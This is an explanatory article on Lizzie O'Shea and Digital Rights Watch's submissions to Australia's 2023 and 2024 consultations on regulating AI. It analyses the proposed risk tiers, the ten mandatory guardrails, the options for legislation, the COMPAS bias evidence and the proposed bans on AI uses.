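# Lizzie O'Shea on AI regulation and mandatory guardrails in Australia

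## Lizzie O'Shea, Digital Rights Watch and the two government consultations

Lizzie O'Shea is an Australian human rights lawyer and author who chairs Digital Rights Watch, a charity that campaigns on privacy, surveillance and other online rights issues. Through the charity, she took part in two Australian government consultations on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 the government asked broadly where existing law fell short. In 2024 it proposed ten mandatory duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. Digital Rights Watch argued for binding rules both times, but the government left the guardrails out of its National AI Plan of December 2025.

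O'Shea specialises in public interest litigation, court cases whose outcomes matter to people beyond the parties. According to Digital Rights Watch's *Our people*, she received the Human Rights Hero Award in 2019 for her campaign against Australia's encryption laws. She sat on the organisation's founding board and in 2020 succeeded its first chair, Tim Singleton Norton, as Digital Rights Watch reported in its annual report for that year. *Our people* still listed her as chair in July 2026. Some short biographies, such as the International Institute of Communications' *Lizzie O'Shea*, less precisely call her the organisation's founder.

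Her book *Future Histories* applies the ideas of past thinkers and movements to current debates about technology. O'Shea explained in *Protecting democracy in an increasingly digital world* (2026) that her aim was to treat technology as a human creation with a human history. One of her examples is the Marine Police Office. Merchants paid for it in the late eighteenth century to watch dock workers on the Thames, and the British state took it over two years later.

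Activists founded Digital Rights Watch in 2016, after a meeting about new laws that required the retention of telecommunications metadata. The charity educates, campaigns and lobbies, and it regards digital rights as human rights that people exercise online. Much of its policy work consists of submissions to government inquiries. Its *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to the first consultation, states that the charity's main concern is how AI and automated decision-making affect people. Automated decision-making covers decisions about people that software makes wholly or partly, whether or not the software counts as AI.

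### Four terms

Risk-based regulation imposes greater duties on activities that could do more harm. For example, a council regulates by risk when it inspects restaurant kitchens often and shops that sell wrapped chocolate rarely.

Rights-based regulation protects people's rights by setting limits that benefits cannot outweigh and giving those harmed a remedy. A landlord may not turn a tenant away because of her race, however good the business reasons, and the tenant can complain to an outside body. Rights-based and risk-based regulation differ when a system is useful but also injures someone. A risk-based regulator asks whether safeguards have made the danger acceptable, while a rights-based one first asks whether the use is permissible at all. In practice people combine the two approaches. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024), for example, called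 for a "human rights risk-based approach".

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and applies its own rules without legal penalties, as with Australia's voluntary code on online misinformation. Under co-regulation, the industry drafts rules under a law, and a regulator registers or enforces them. Australian search engines work under a co-regulatory code that industry bodies drafted under the Online Safety Act 2021. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, asked for changes to cover generative AI before registering the code in September 2023, and it became enforceable in March 2024. If the draft had failed to meet the Act's requirements, the commissioner could have written a standard instead.

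### The 2023 discussion paper

On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", to find gaps in Australia's existing rules and ideas for filling them. Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, presented it in his statement *Safe and responsible AI* as the start of a discussion about safeguards. The department asked the public 20 questions, as the law firm Cornwalls noted in *Mind the Gap*, and the last was whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary, self-regulated or mandatory. In *Calculated risk* (2023), another law firm, Corrs Chambers Westgarth, highlighted questions about whether particular sectors needed their own rules, how to treat the large models behind tools such as ChatGPT, and whether to ban some uses of AI.

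The department also offered a draft risk table with three tiers (Box 4). The version below follows the summary in Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*.

| Tier | Likely impact | Main duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training | Chess programs, spam filters, chatbots that direct customers to service options |
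| Medium | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management | First check of a business loan applicant's credit, assessment of students and teachers, chatbots that direct citizens to emergency services |
| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with outside expert review, published explanations, further risk management | Surgical robots, self-driving cars that make real-time decisions |

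Much the same duties apply in each tier, but they become stricter in the higher ones. A company could assess a spam filter by itself, but outside experts would have to review its assessment of a surgical robot. Corrs Chambers Westgarth also listed human sign-off on certain high-risk decisions among the draft elements, and noted that the department itself doubted this would be practical where a system makes decisions in bulk. The tier depended more on the consequences of a use than on the technology, so a chatbot directing people who need an ambulance is in a higher tier than one directing people who want a refund.

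The draft had no tier for forbidden uses. The department had modelled it on the European Union's AI Act, which was then still before the European Parliament and included a category of "unacceptable risk" for practices that the EU would ban, such as social scoring by governments. In Australia, the department was only consulting on whether to ban any uses. Digital Rights Watch supported a risk-based approach in general but thought the draft table was too crude to identify the risks of AI.

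The department received 510 submissions, 447 of them public, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report. In the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024), ministers accepted that existing law probably did not deal adequately with known risks. They promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings and to leave low-risk uses largely alone. Respondents had broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

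### The 2024 proposals paper

Eight months later, the government published a draft scheme in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It has the same title as the 2023 discussion paper, but it set out draft duties and options for putting them into law. The trade news site Information Age likened the plan to Europe's rules in *Australian govt proposes EU-style AI regulations*.

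An organisation would begin by deciding whether its use of AI was high-risk. The department proposed six principles for this. Five concern the kind of harm that a use might do:

- to an individual's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations;
- to an individual's physical or mental health or safety;
- to an individual through adverse legal effects, defamation or something similarly significant;
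- to groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The remaining principle is the severity and extent of those harms, including how many people they would affect and how likely they are.

Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Facial recognition is not necessarily high-risk when it unlocks a person's own phone, but it could well be when it decides who may use an essential service.

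The EU had adopted a fixed list of high-risk uses and Canada had proposed one, but the department preferred principles because a list can catch harmless applications and miss new ones. The drawback is that the organisation that wants to use a system makes the first judgement about its risk. The principles mention human rights, but this did not make the scheme rights-based regulation. The relevant principle covers only harm to rights "without justification", and the department explained that a sufficiently strong public interest can justify an interference. A finding of high risk would impose duties rather than prohibit the use. As in 2023, the department only asked whether the government should ban some uses and how it should define them.

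The department put general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many tasks, in a separate category. It proposed applying the guardrails to all of them because nobody can foresee every use of such a model. It also asked about a narrower test, such as a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used to train a model.

For systems in either category, developers and deployers (the organisations that build AI and those that supply or use it in a product or service) would have to follow ten guardrails:

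1. Publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the rules.
2. Run a risk management process.
3. Protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene.
6. Tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI has generated content.
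7. Give people whom the system affects a way to challenge its use or results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain.
9. Keep records that third parties can check.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the organisation has complied with the guardrails.

The developer of the CV scanner would test the software before selling it and explain its limits to the employer. The employer would tell applicants about the scanner, handle their complaints and report serious failures to the developer. Where it is impractical for a person to oversee every decision, the department would accept a design that lets someone review and reverse a decision later.

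The department left open whether developers could assess their own conformity or would need an outside body or a regulator to do it. Under self-assessment, a system could have reached the market before any outsider had examined it. The complaint process in the seventh guardrail was internal to the organisation, so a rejected job applicant seeking a remedy beyond it would have depended on other laws, such as discrimination law, and on whatever enforcement came with the legal route the government chose.

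Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach and the first of three such routes, the government would adapt existing laws one by one. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and each regulator could fit the guardrails to its own field. But some regulators might move slowly or define AI differently, and in many sectors the law cannot impose duties before a product goes on sale.

Option 2 was a framework law. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other Acts to refer to those definitions. The guardrails would apply in a given field only after such an amendment, and the existing regulator would then enforce them with its existing penalties. This would avoid the inconsistent definitions of Option 1 but leave gaps in enforcement, particularly over developers, because many current laws cover only the businesses that use a system.

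Under Option 3, Parliament would pass a single AI Act for the whole economy, with duties enforceable in their own right and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department expected only this option to extend duties consistently to developers. It warned that the Act could duplicate other laws and that a regulator would need time and money. To limit overlap, a sector's own law could take precedence where it already gave equal protection, as medical device law might. Digital Rights Watch chose this option in its 2024 submission.

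Alongside the proposals, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It was consistent with the proposed mandatory guardrails, and organisations could follow it immediately to prepare for them, but it created no legal duty.

### Who speaks in the sources

Evidence about O'Shea's position comes from Digital Rights Watch submissions, statements in her own name and the government's record. Some of these sources are stronger evidence than others.

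A submission shows the organisation's position, but often not who drafted it. The 2023 submission lists Samantha Floreani as its contact, and Floreani also posted the summary on the organisation's website, *Submission* (2023). O'Shea was chair at the time and presumably agreed with its main points, but that doesn't show that she wrote it. The 2024 submission on guardrails lists only O'Shea as its contact. This ties her to it more closely, although a contact answers officials' questions and need not be the author. A third document, Digital Rights Watch's *Submission Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law 2024* (2024), lists two contacts, O'Shea and Kate Bower, the organisation's digital rights advocate. People at the organisation plainly share policy work. By 2026 the deputy chair, Tom Sulston, was also head of policy, and a campaigner, Dale Clisby, worked mainly on harms from AI.

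Signed articles and quoted remarks are better evidence of O'Shea's own views, at least at the time. In her October 2026 article, she complained that parliament had on average only five days to consider each of more than 100 security bills. Digital Rights Watch had raised a similar worry in 2023 about industry codes that escape parliamentary scrutiny. Such a match makes it more likely that a submission reflects her thinking, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

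Government documents show what ministers and officials proposed or decided and the reasons they gave, but they are poor evidence of who influenced the government. Almost all the submissions in 2023 called for the government to act on the harms of AI, so when ministers agreed with Digital Rights Watch, they were also agreeing with hundreds of others.

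## The 2023 submission: present harms, human rights and distrust of voluntary codes

Digital Rights Watch set out its early position most fully in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, dated 26 July 2023. The submission argues that AI already harms people and that the government should regulate those harms now. The charity expected some uses of AI, such as the early detection of disease, to benefit the public, and it did not think strict rules would threaten those benefits. It thought an earlier federal taskforce had focused too much on removing regulatory barriers, and it welcomed the department's new attention to safeguards.

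### Human rights

Digital Rights Watch gave examples of several kinds of harm. A false facial recognition match can lead to one person's wrongful arrest, while predictive policing can lead officers to profile a whole racial group. Some systems allocate benefits unfairly. In 2019, for example, a complaint alleged that Apple's credit card gave a woman a lower limit than a man with a similar credit rating. Other systems learn from old data and repeat the stereotypes in it.

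Australia had no federal human rights act, and the charity wanted the government to make one a priority. Lawmakers would then consider human rights whenever they wrote AI legislation, and people whose rights an AI system had violated could seek justice themselves. A separate Charter of Digital Rights and Principles, modelled on a European Union declaration, would explain how existing rights apply to new technologies.

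An act of this kind could cover systems that no AI law had anticipated. But Digital Rights Watch did not specify whether the act should bind companies as well as public bodies. This matters because the charity's examples include both predictive policing by police forces and credit limits set by private lenders.

### The COMPAS example

Digital Rights Watch cited COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, as perhaps one of the worst and best-known examples of algorithmic harm. It called the tool racially biased because it inaccurately predicted that Black defendants were "twice as likely to reoffend" as white defendants.

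The claim goes back to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the American investigative newsroom published in May 2016. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where the authorities mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as "higher risk". They then checked whether police had arrested each of 7,214 people again within two years. The last two rows below follow from their counts.

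| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among all defendants | 59% | 35% |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

The charity's wording misstates this result. COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk about 1.7 times as often as white defendants, and part of that gap matched a real difference in new arrests. The doubling applies to defendants who were not arrested again. Among them, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly rated higher risk. That is arguably worse than the overall gap, because a mistaken score could have kept someone in jail before trial.

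Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because it classified Black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the people the tool wrongly classified as future criminals.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Suppose that 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 and 40 in another. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group as higher-risk, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who did not reoffend. In the second it flags 40 people, 16 of them wrongly, which is 27% of the 60 who did not reoffend. As long as groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, these measures cannot all be equal across groups. A law that merely required AI to be "fair" would leave someone else to choose the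 measure.

The newsroom's data was also flawed. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the way the reporters built their dataset inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction changes the last rows of the table but has little effect on the first two, so the racial gap in mistakes remains.

Digital Rights Watch added that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice experience. The wording closely follows Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), which has "expertise" instead of "experience". Dressel and Farid showed each of 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A simple formula using two facts about a defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS,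 which used 137.

That finding does not extend to risk tools in general. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment in 2020 and got much the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The evidence therefore supports the charity's warning about unequal errors more strongly than any suggestion that such tools predict no better than laypeople.

### Four faults in the risk table

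Digital Rights Watch agreed that duties should increase with the harm a system could do, but objected to the department's three-tier table for four reasons.

The table merged the risks of a technology with the risks of its uses. Road law treats these separately. Cars must meet safety standards, and drivers must be sober, old enough and within the speed limit. Similarly, a facial recognition model might have to meet an accuracy standard before being sold, while separate rules limited how police could use it.

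The table would also work only if organisations could foresee a system's impact well enough to choose a tier. AI can do harm quickly, on a large scale and in unexpected ways, and its behaviour can change with new data or in a new setting. The charity therefore asked for monitoring and repeated assessments. It also suggested relying on facts that are clear from the start. Systems used by police or in healthcare, housing or welfare would fall into a higher tier by default, and those that process personal information would carry a higher risk status.

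Such defaults reduce guesswork, but they apply to many systems. Spam filters, for example, scan private correspondence, yet the department had put them in the lowest tier, and few people would want outside experts to review them.

Another objection was that "low risk" systems can do serious harm together or over time. They may gradually change how people spend or gamble, or collect more and more personal information about the same user. A table that rates systems one by one misses this. The table also had no category for banned uses, although the EU's draft law did.

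The department's 2024 proposals partly addressed this by putting general-purpose models in a separate category and requiring organisations to monitor systems after release. But each organisation would have assessed its own system, so nobody would have been responsible for adding up small effects across systems.

Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, another advocacy group's submission to the 2023 consultation, points to a further weakness: organisations may have an incentive to understate their own risks. Reset Tech wanted regulators or legislators to set strict criteria for assigning risk tiers.

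### The case against voluntary codes

On Digital Rights Watch's website, Floreani wrote that the charity was generally against voluntary codes and did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The submission is milder. In it, the charity conceded that voluntary schemes may work when companies want to show customers and others that they use AI in a trustworthy way, but argued that the schemes fall short because a company that ignores them suffers no consequence.

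The submission offered three Australian cases. The first was the federal government's eight AI Ethics Principles, which it called "functionally ineffective" because they don't explain in enough detail how to achieve each one. It preferred the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose risk framework suggests technical measures. The complaint is partly about vagueness, which better voluntary guidance could fix without penalties.

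The voluntary code on online misinformation had drawn criticism for failing to deal with the problem. As evidence, the charity cited a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney and a newspaper report of a warning from the media regulator.

The submission's remaining case was co-regulation under the Online Safety Act. The industry codes had taken a long time and given industry and the regulator much of the power to decide the rules. The charity feared weak codes, but it also feared that codes could create requirements beyond the scope of the original Act, with little public debate and without the human rights assessment that accompanies a bill through parliament.

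The search engine code supports both sides of the argument. The eSafety Commissioner secured changes to cover generative AI within months of its arrival in search. Parliament could hardly have acted as quickly, but it never debated the changes. Digital Rights Watch asked the department to take such problems into account when considering self-regulation or co-regulation. Reset Tech Australia went further and advised the department to avoid voluntary and co-regulatory models altogether.

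### Do ethics codes change behaviour?

Digital Rights Watch also cited empirical research for its claim that AI principles and ethics codes have minimal impact on engineers who develop AI. The source was the 2020 journal version of an article by the German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff. The preprint, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff 2019), compared 21 sets of guidelines and found that most covered accountability, privacy and fairness. Hagendorff argued that companies publish such guidelines partly to persuade legislators that binding laws are unnecessary. He did not himself test whether guidelines affect engineers, but concluded from an experiment by other researchers that the effect of codes was "almost zero".

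McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) reported the experiment in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and to decide what to do in 11 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to take code home or write software that cheats an emissions test. About half first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the dilemmas.

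This evidence is weaker than the charity's sentence implies. The ACM code covers computing in general, not just AI, and the participants reported what they would do in hypothetical situations rather than being observed at work. The comparison group had also heard about ethics, so the experiment could only measure the code's additional effect.

The groups were also small. In a dilemma about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one option, compared with 59% of those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. McNamara and colleagues noted that several studies in other fields had found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, while others had found no effect.

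One of their side results fits the charity's argument better. Nineteen students recognised the emissions dilemma as the Volkswagen scandal, which had cost the company billions of dollars, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write the software. Knowing what happens to offenders may influence people more than a list of principles does, though the students who recognised the scandal may have differed from the rest in other ways.

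### What businesses reported in 2024

Better Australian evidence appeared a year after the submission. The research firm Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 people who made decisions about AI at organisations with at least 20 employees for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), which the government's National AI Centre sponsored. On average, 78% agreed with statements that their organisation followed the eight AI Ethics Principles, but only 29% had adopted the practices the researchers matched to those statements.

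The survey does not support Husic's claim in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, and that this was correct in only 29% of cases. Both figures are averages across eight principles, and each principle has a single example practice that may not be a good test of it. For instance, 82% agreed that their systems were human-centred, while 22% had assessed risks and opportunities for human rights. An organisation could sincerely agree that its systems were human-centred without having done such an assessment.

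The figures on complaints can be compared more fairly. Seventy-three per cent of respondents said they had a timely process for people to challenge AI, but only 30% had set up a way for the public to seek recourse when a system harmed them. Two-thirds had heard of the AI Ethics Principles before the survey, so ignorance of the principles doesn't fully explain the gap.

The next survey is a rough test of whether more detailed voluntary guidance helps. The government issued its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) found that 33% of organisations reported having it in place by the following April and May. The average score for responsible practice was 43 out of 100, one point lower than the year before. Eight months is a short trial, and the researchers had added new practices to the index, but the results don't suggest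 that the standard quickly changed what most organisations did. Neither survey shows how much binding rules would have achieved.

### Privacy law as AI regulation

Digital Rights Watch called data the fuel of the AI industry and argued that the government could regulate AI by regulating data. Large technology companies had an advantage because they had spent years gathering personal information under light regulation. Many AI systems use information collected for another purpose or traded by data brokers. Tighter limits on reuse and resale would cut off part of that supply. The charity also suggested requiring developers to declare their training data.

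The submission's example of enforcement was an order the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in May 2023 to stop Ring, Amazon's home camera company, from profiting from unlawfully collected data. Such an order affects AI directly because it takes away the benefit of a model built on that data.

Some problems arise even when nobody hands over sensitive information. Facebook could predict users' sexuality and political beliefs from their behaviour on the site. Australia's privacy regulator had already advised that inferring such details counts as collecting them, and the charity wanted this written into the Privacy Act. A system that isn't given a person's race can still discriminate by using a postcode that closely tracks it. A model that fits its training data too closely may reveal private details from that data in its answers.

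The charity proposed three rights for individuals:

- to object to automated decision-making and opt out of it;
- to have a decision reviewed, and to appeal it, if software made it wholly or partly;
- to receive a plain-language explanation of how the system works, how it reached the decision and what personal information it used.

The words "or partly" make the right to review broad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may avoid the restriction by involving a person in a meaningful way. Under the charity's version, a customer could appeal even if a bank officer had made the final decision with the help of a credit score. However, software now contributes to so many decisions that organisations might face a very large number of appeals.

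By October 2024 Digital Rights Watch was linking privacy directly to the guardrails. In its guardrails submission, reprinted in its *Submission to the Treasury* (2024), the charity welcomed a first bill to amend the Privacy Act but complained that dozens of other agreed reforms had no timetable. These included a broader definition of personal information, stronger rules on consent, a test of whether a use of data is "fair and reasonable", and the removal of some exemptions. The charity wrote that the delay "undermines our confidence that the guardrails will do the job".

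The worry is reasonable because the third guardrail would have made developers manage the quality and origin of their data, but the Privacy Act determines much of what they may collect. A company could have kept perfect records of data that people had never knowingly agreed to share. In November Digital Rights Watch called for the remaining reforms within six months of the next election. It had always accepted that privacy law could not solve everything, since some AI systems use no personal information.

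### The dispute over existential risk

A few months before the submission, the release of ChatGPT had set off many public warnings, some from AI executives, that the technology might endanger humanity. Digital Rights Watch urged the department not to let "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction" distract it. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The charity argued that more than a decade of research had documented real harms, and that both frightening and optimistic predictions help companies that want to sell their products under light regulation. Floreani warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

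The submission supports this view with two magazine essays, which are commentary rather than studies of risk. A footnote wrongly credits one of them to *The Washington Post* instead of *The Washington Spectator*. The argument about motives also has limited force, because a warning may suit a company and still be true. Work on catastrophic risks can distract from present harms by taking time and attention away from them, but many of the same duties apply to both. For example, testing before release may reveal that one model is racially biased and that another can provide dangerous information about weapons.

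The department took catastrophic risks more seriously in 2024. According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, an unsigned summary of another submission on the proposals, the department acknowledged in its proposals paper that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weapons. The department also discussed humans losing control of the most advanced, or "frontier", systems and accidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

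The group behind that summary supported binding duties for frontier developers. It thought that requiring them to identify and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at the leading laboratories. But it doubted that one set of guardrails could suit every model, developer and user, and expected that approach to produce too much regulation in some places, too little in others, or both.

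The two organisations disagreed about which dangers deserved attention, but both wanted binding rules for companies. Distrust of self-regulation is also relevant to catastrophic risks, because developers have written their own frameworks for managing them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with established risk management practice. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored only 54%.

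## The 2024 submission: enforcement, bans and the EU AI Act as a model

Digital Rights Watch responded to the proposals paper on 7 October 2024, and the next month it attached that response as an appendix to a submission on consumer law. The charity welcomed the guardrails as a sign that the government was taking the risks of AI more seriously. But it said their value was hard to judge until the government decided how to punish organisations that broke them and which AI systems to ban.

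### Bans before guardrails

The guardrails govern how organisations build and run a high-risk system. Digital Rights Watch wanted an earlier assessment of whether certain tools should exist, "even if they comply with the guardrails as a matter of process". Suppose a company sells schools software that guesses students' emotions from their faces. The company could test it on students of every background and keep good records, and the schools could inform parents and answer their complaints. They would all have followed the guardrails, but the schools would still be monitoring children's faces all day. The EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition in schools, however carefully the developer has tested it.

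The charity went too far in calling bans the "inevitable conclusion" of a human rights approach, because human rights law often allows a proportionate interference with a right. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources allowed for this in its test for high-risk AI. In *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted organisations to justify any limit on people's rights, but also wanted to prohibit a few uses outright, such as social scoring. A ban makes most sense where a use is hardly ever justified, or where the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether its use is justified.

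Digital Rights Watch warned that the guardrails could end up as statements that executives "are encouraged to think about, but not much else", the same words it had used in 2023 about the voluntary AI Ethics Principles. The comparison is a little unfair, because the department proposed the guardrails as legal duties. But the department had not proposed specific penalties, so a company could not have worked out what it risked by skipping its conformity assessment. Under Options 1 and 2, penalties would have come from existing laws and differed between sectors. Under Option 3, the department mentioned only a "monitoring and enforcement regime".

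### Option 1 or Option 3

Digital Rights Watch thought Option 1, which would add the guardrails to existing laws one by one, was "at risk of being functionally equivalent to inaction". The government would have had to amend laws on privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property, consumer protection and discrimination, among others, which the charity expected to be slow and politically contested. This seems plausible, given that the privacy reforms stalled even though they concerned a single Act.

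Some opponents of a separate AI Act also had doubts about Option 1. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, thought Option 1 might not strengthen existing laws enough and would probably leave gaps. The OAIC and the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, preferred Option 2, the framework law.

The charity generally supported Option 3, a single AI Act, mainly because it offered better enforcement. It suggested that an AI regulator might need to:

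- obtain information from the industry;
- intervene in the way developers carry out the guardrails;
- advise developers and deployers;
- act as a clearing house for complaints;
- recommend policy changes based on those complaints.

The clearing house would bring together complaints that the guardrails would leave with separate organisations. Under the seventh guardrail, a rejected job applicant would complain to the employer. If 50 employers used the same faulty CV scanner, each might receive one or two complaints and think little of them. A regulator that received them all could notice the pattern and raise it with the developer.

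The Australian Human Rights Commission also chose Option 3, as did the consumer body ACCAN in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) and the Australian Academy of Science in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024). But the commission cautioned that an AI Act would not solve every problem or be a quick solution. Parliament had just made it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes, and the commission did not want similar reforms to wait for an AI Act.

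The OAIC made the most detailed case against a separate AI regulator. The third guardrail alone, on data, overlaps with privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law, and the OAIC doubted that one new body could work effectively across all of these. It also thought people would not know where to complain. It suggested strengthening existing laws first, improving coordination between regulators, and perhaps considering an AI regulator later.

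The OAIC had an interest in this outcome, since it called itself "in many ways the default regulator of AI" and would have kept that role. Its point about expertise is still good. The confusion over complaints is easier to solve, because a clearing house could pass each one to the right regulator. The OAIC itself wanted a coordinating body to do this.

Digital Rights Watch did not discuss Option 2, although it was the main alternative to an AI Act (Option 3). Part of the charity's objection to Option 1 also applies to Option 2, because Parliament would still have had to amend the law sector by sector. But an AI Act would not have been quick either, since the government would have needed to set up or choose a regulator.

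### Cost and flexibility

The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) describes Option 3 as too heavy-handed. The association wanted a narrow version of Option 2 that left the details to technical standards, and it opposed compulsory outside audits because AI auditing barely existed as a profession. It also wanted "high-risk" to cover only systems that posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. That test would cover a faulty surgical robot more easily than a hiring tool that discriminates slightly against thousands of people.

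The association claimed that the EU's definition of AI was broad enough to include Excel's auto-sum function, but this example is weak because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Its other example is stronger, because the EU uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations to help identify the riskiest general-purpose models, and such a number may soon be out of date.

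The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank, also raised the question of cost. Its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* argued that rules modelled on the EU Act had already proved expensive in Europe, citing a study from December 2021, before the EU had adopted the Act. None of the Act's duties for AI systems applied until February 2025, so the study could only have been a forecast.

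Its argument about testing is better. The fourth guardrail would have required developers to test their systems without settling what the tests should show. The aim might be to detect discrimination in criminal justice, or to check reliability in a power grid. The center wanted the government to define such aims for each sector first. The dispute over how to measure fairness in COMPAS shows the difficulty. But this is a reason to specify the duties more precisely, which a regulator under Option 3 could also do.

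### The list of bans and the EU Act

In 2023, Digital Rights Watch had already recommended an AI law in line with the EU's, which was still a draft. The recommended law would have a category of "unacceptable risk" or "no-go zone" for banned practices. One of the group's reasons was that similar laws would make it easier for multinational companies to comply, since they often choose one country's rules as a baseline and accept that they may be breaking the rules elsewhere.

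The European Commission first proposed that the EU AI Act ban certain kinds of manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and real-time biometric identification by police. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), negotiations added more prohibitions to the final Act, and groups such as EDRi and Access Now played an important role in protecting fundamental rights.

By October 2024 the EU AI Act was law, and the charity proposed five bans "following the lead of the EU", though only one closely matches the Act.

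| Ban that Digital Rights Watch proposed | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Uses that pose a high risk to human rights, "such as in healthcare, education, and policing" | Mostly permitted, with duties for high-risk systems; a few specific bans |
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploitation of vulnerable people | Banned where harmful |
| Inferring sensitive characteristics, such as political opinions or sexual orientation | Banned only when the system uses biometric data, with some exceptions |
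| Real-time facial recognition in public places | Banned only for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| "The weaponisation of AI" | Outside the Act if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |

The first item differs most from the Act. Under EU law, schools may use AI to decide admissions and police may use it to assess the reliability of evidence, as long as they and the developers meet the duties for high-risk systems. The Act does ban some practices in these fields, including most emotion recognition in schools and the use of profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

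Read literally, the charity's first ban would have prohibited many of the systems that the guardrails were meant to regulate. It also conflicts with the 2023 submission, in which the charity wanted only a higher risk tier for healthcare and policing. The charity probably meant that some uses in these fields should be banned, but it did not say which.

Digital Rights Watch's proposed ban on inferring sensitive characteristics was broader than the Act's. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos to target advertising. The Act bans this because it involves biometric data. If the platform made the same guess from the pages users had liked, this ban would not apply, although data protection law might. Digital Rights Watch would have banned both, which fits its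 earlier concern about Facebook's ability to infer such details from behaviour.

The proposed ban on weaponisation has no counterpart in the Act. The Act excludes defence partly because EU countries keep responsibility for national security and partly because international law already covers the conduct of war (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The department likewise proposed to treat defence separately. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, advised against broad exemptions for defence and national security bodies, a more limited request than a ban. Digital Rights Watch did not define weaponisation, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered only weapons that choose their own targets or also, for example, software that helps a ship intercept missiles.

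The charity also left out several practices that the EU bans, including social scoring, which it had mentioned in 2023, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. It offered its list only as examples, so it may have supported banning these too.

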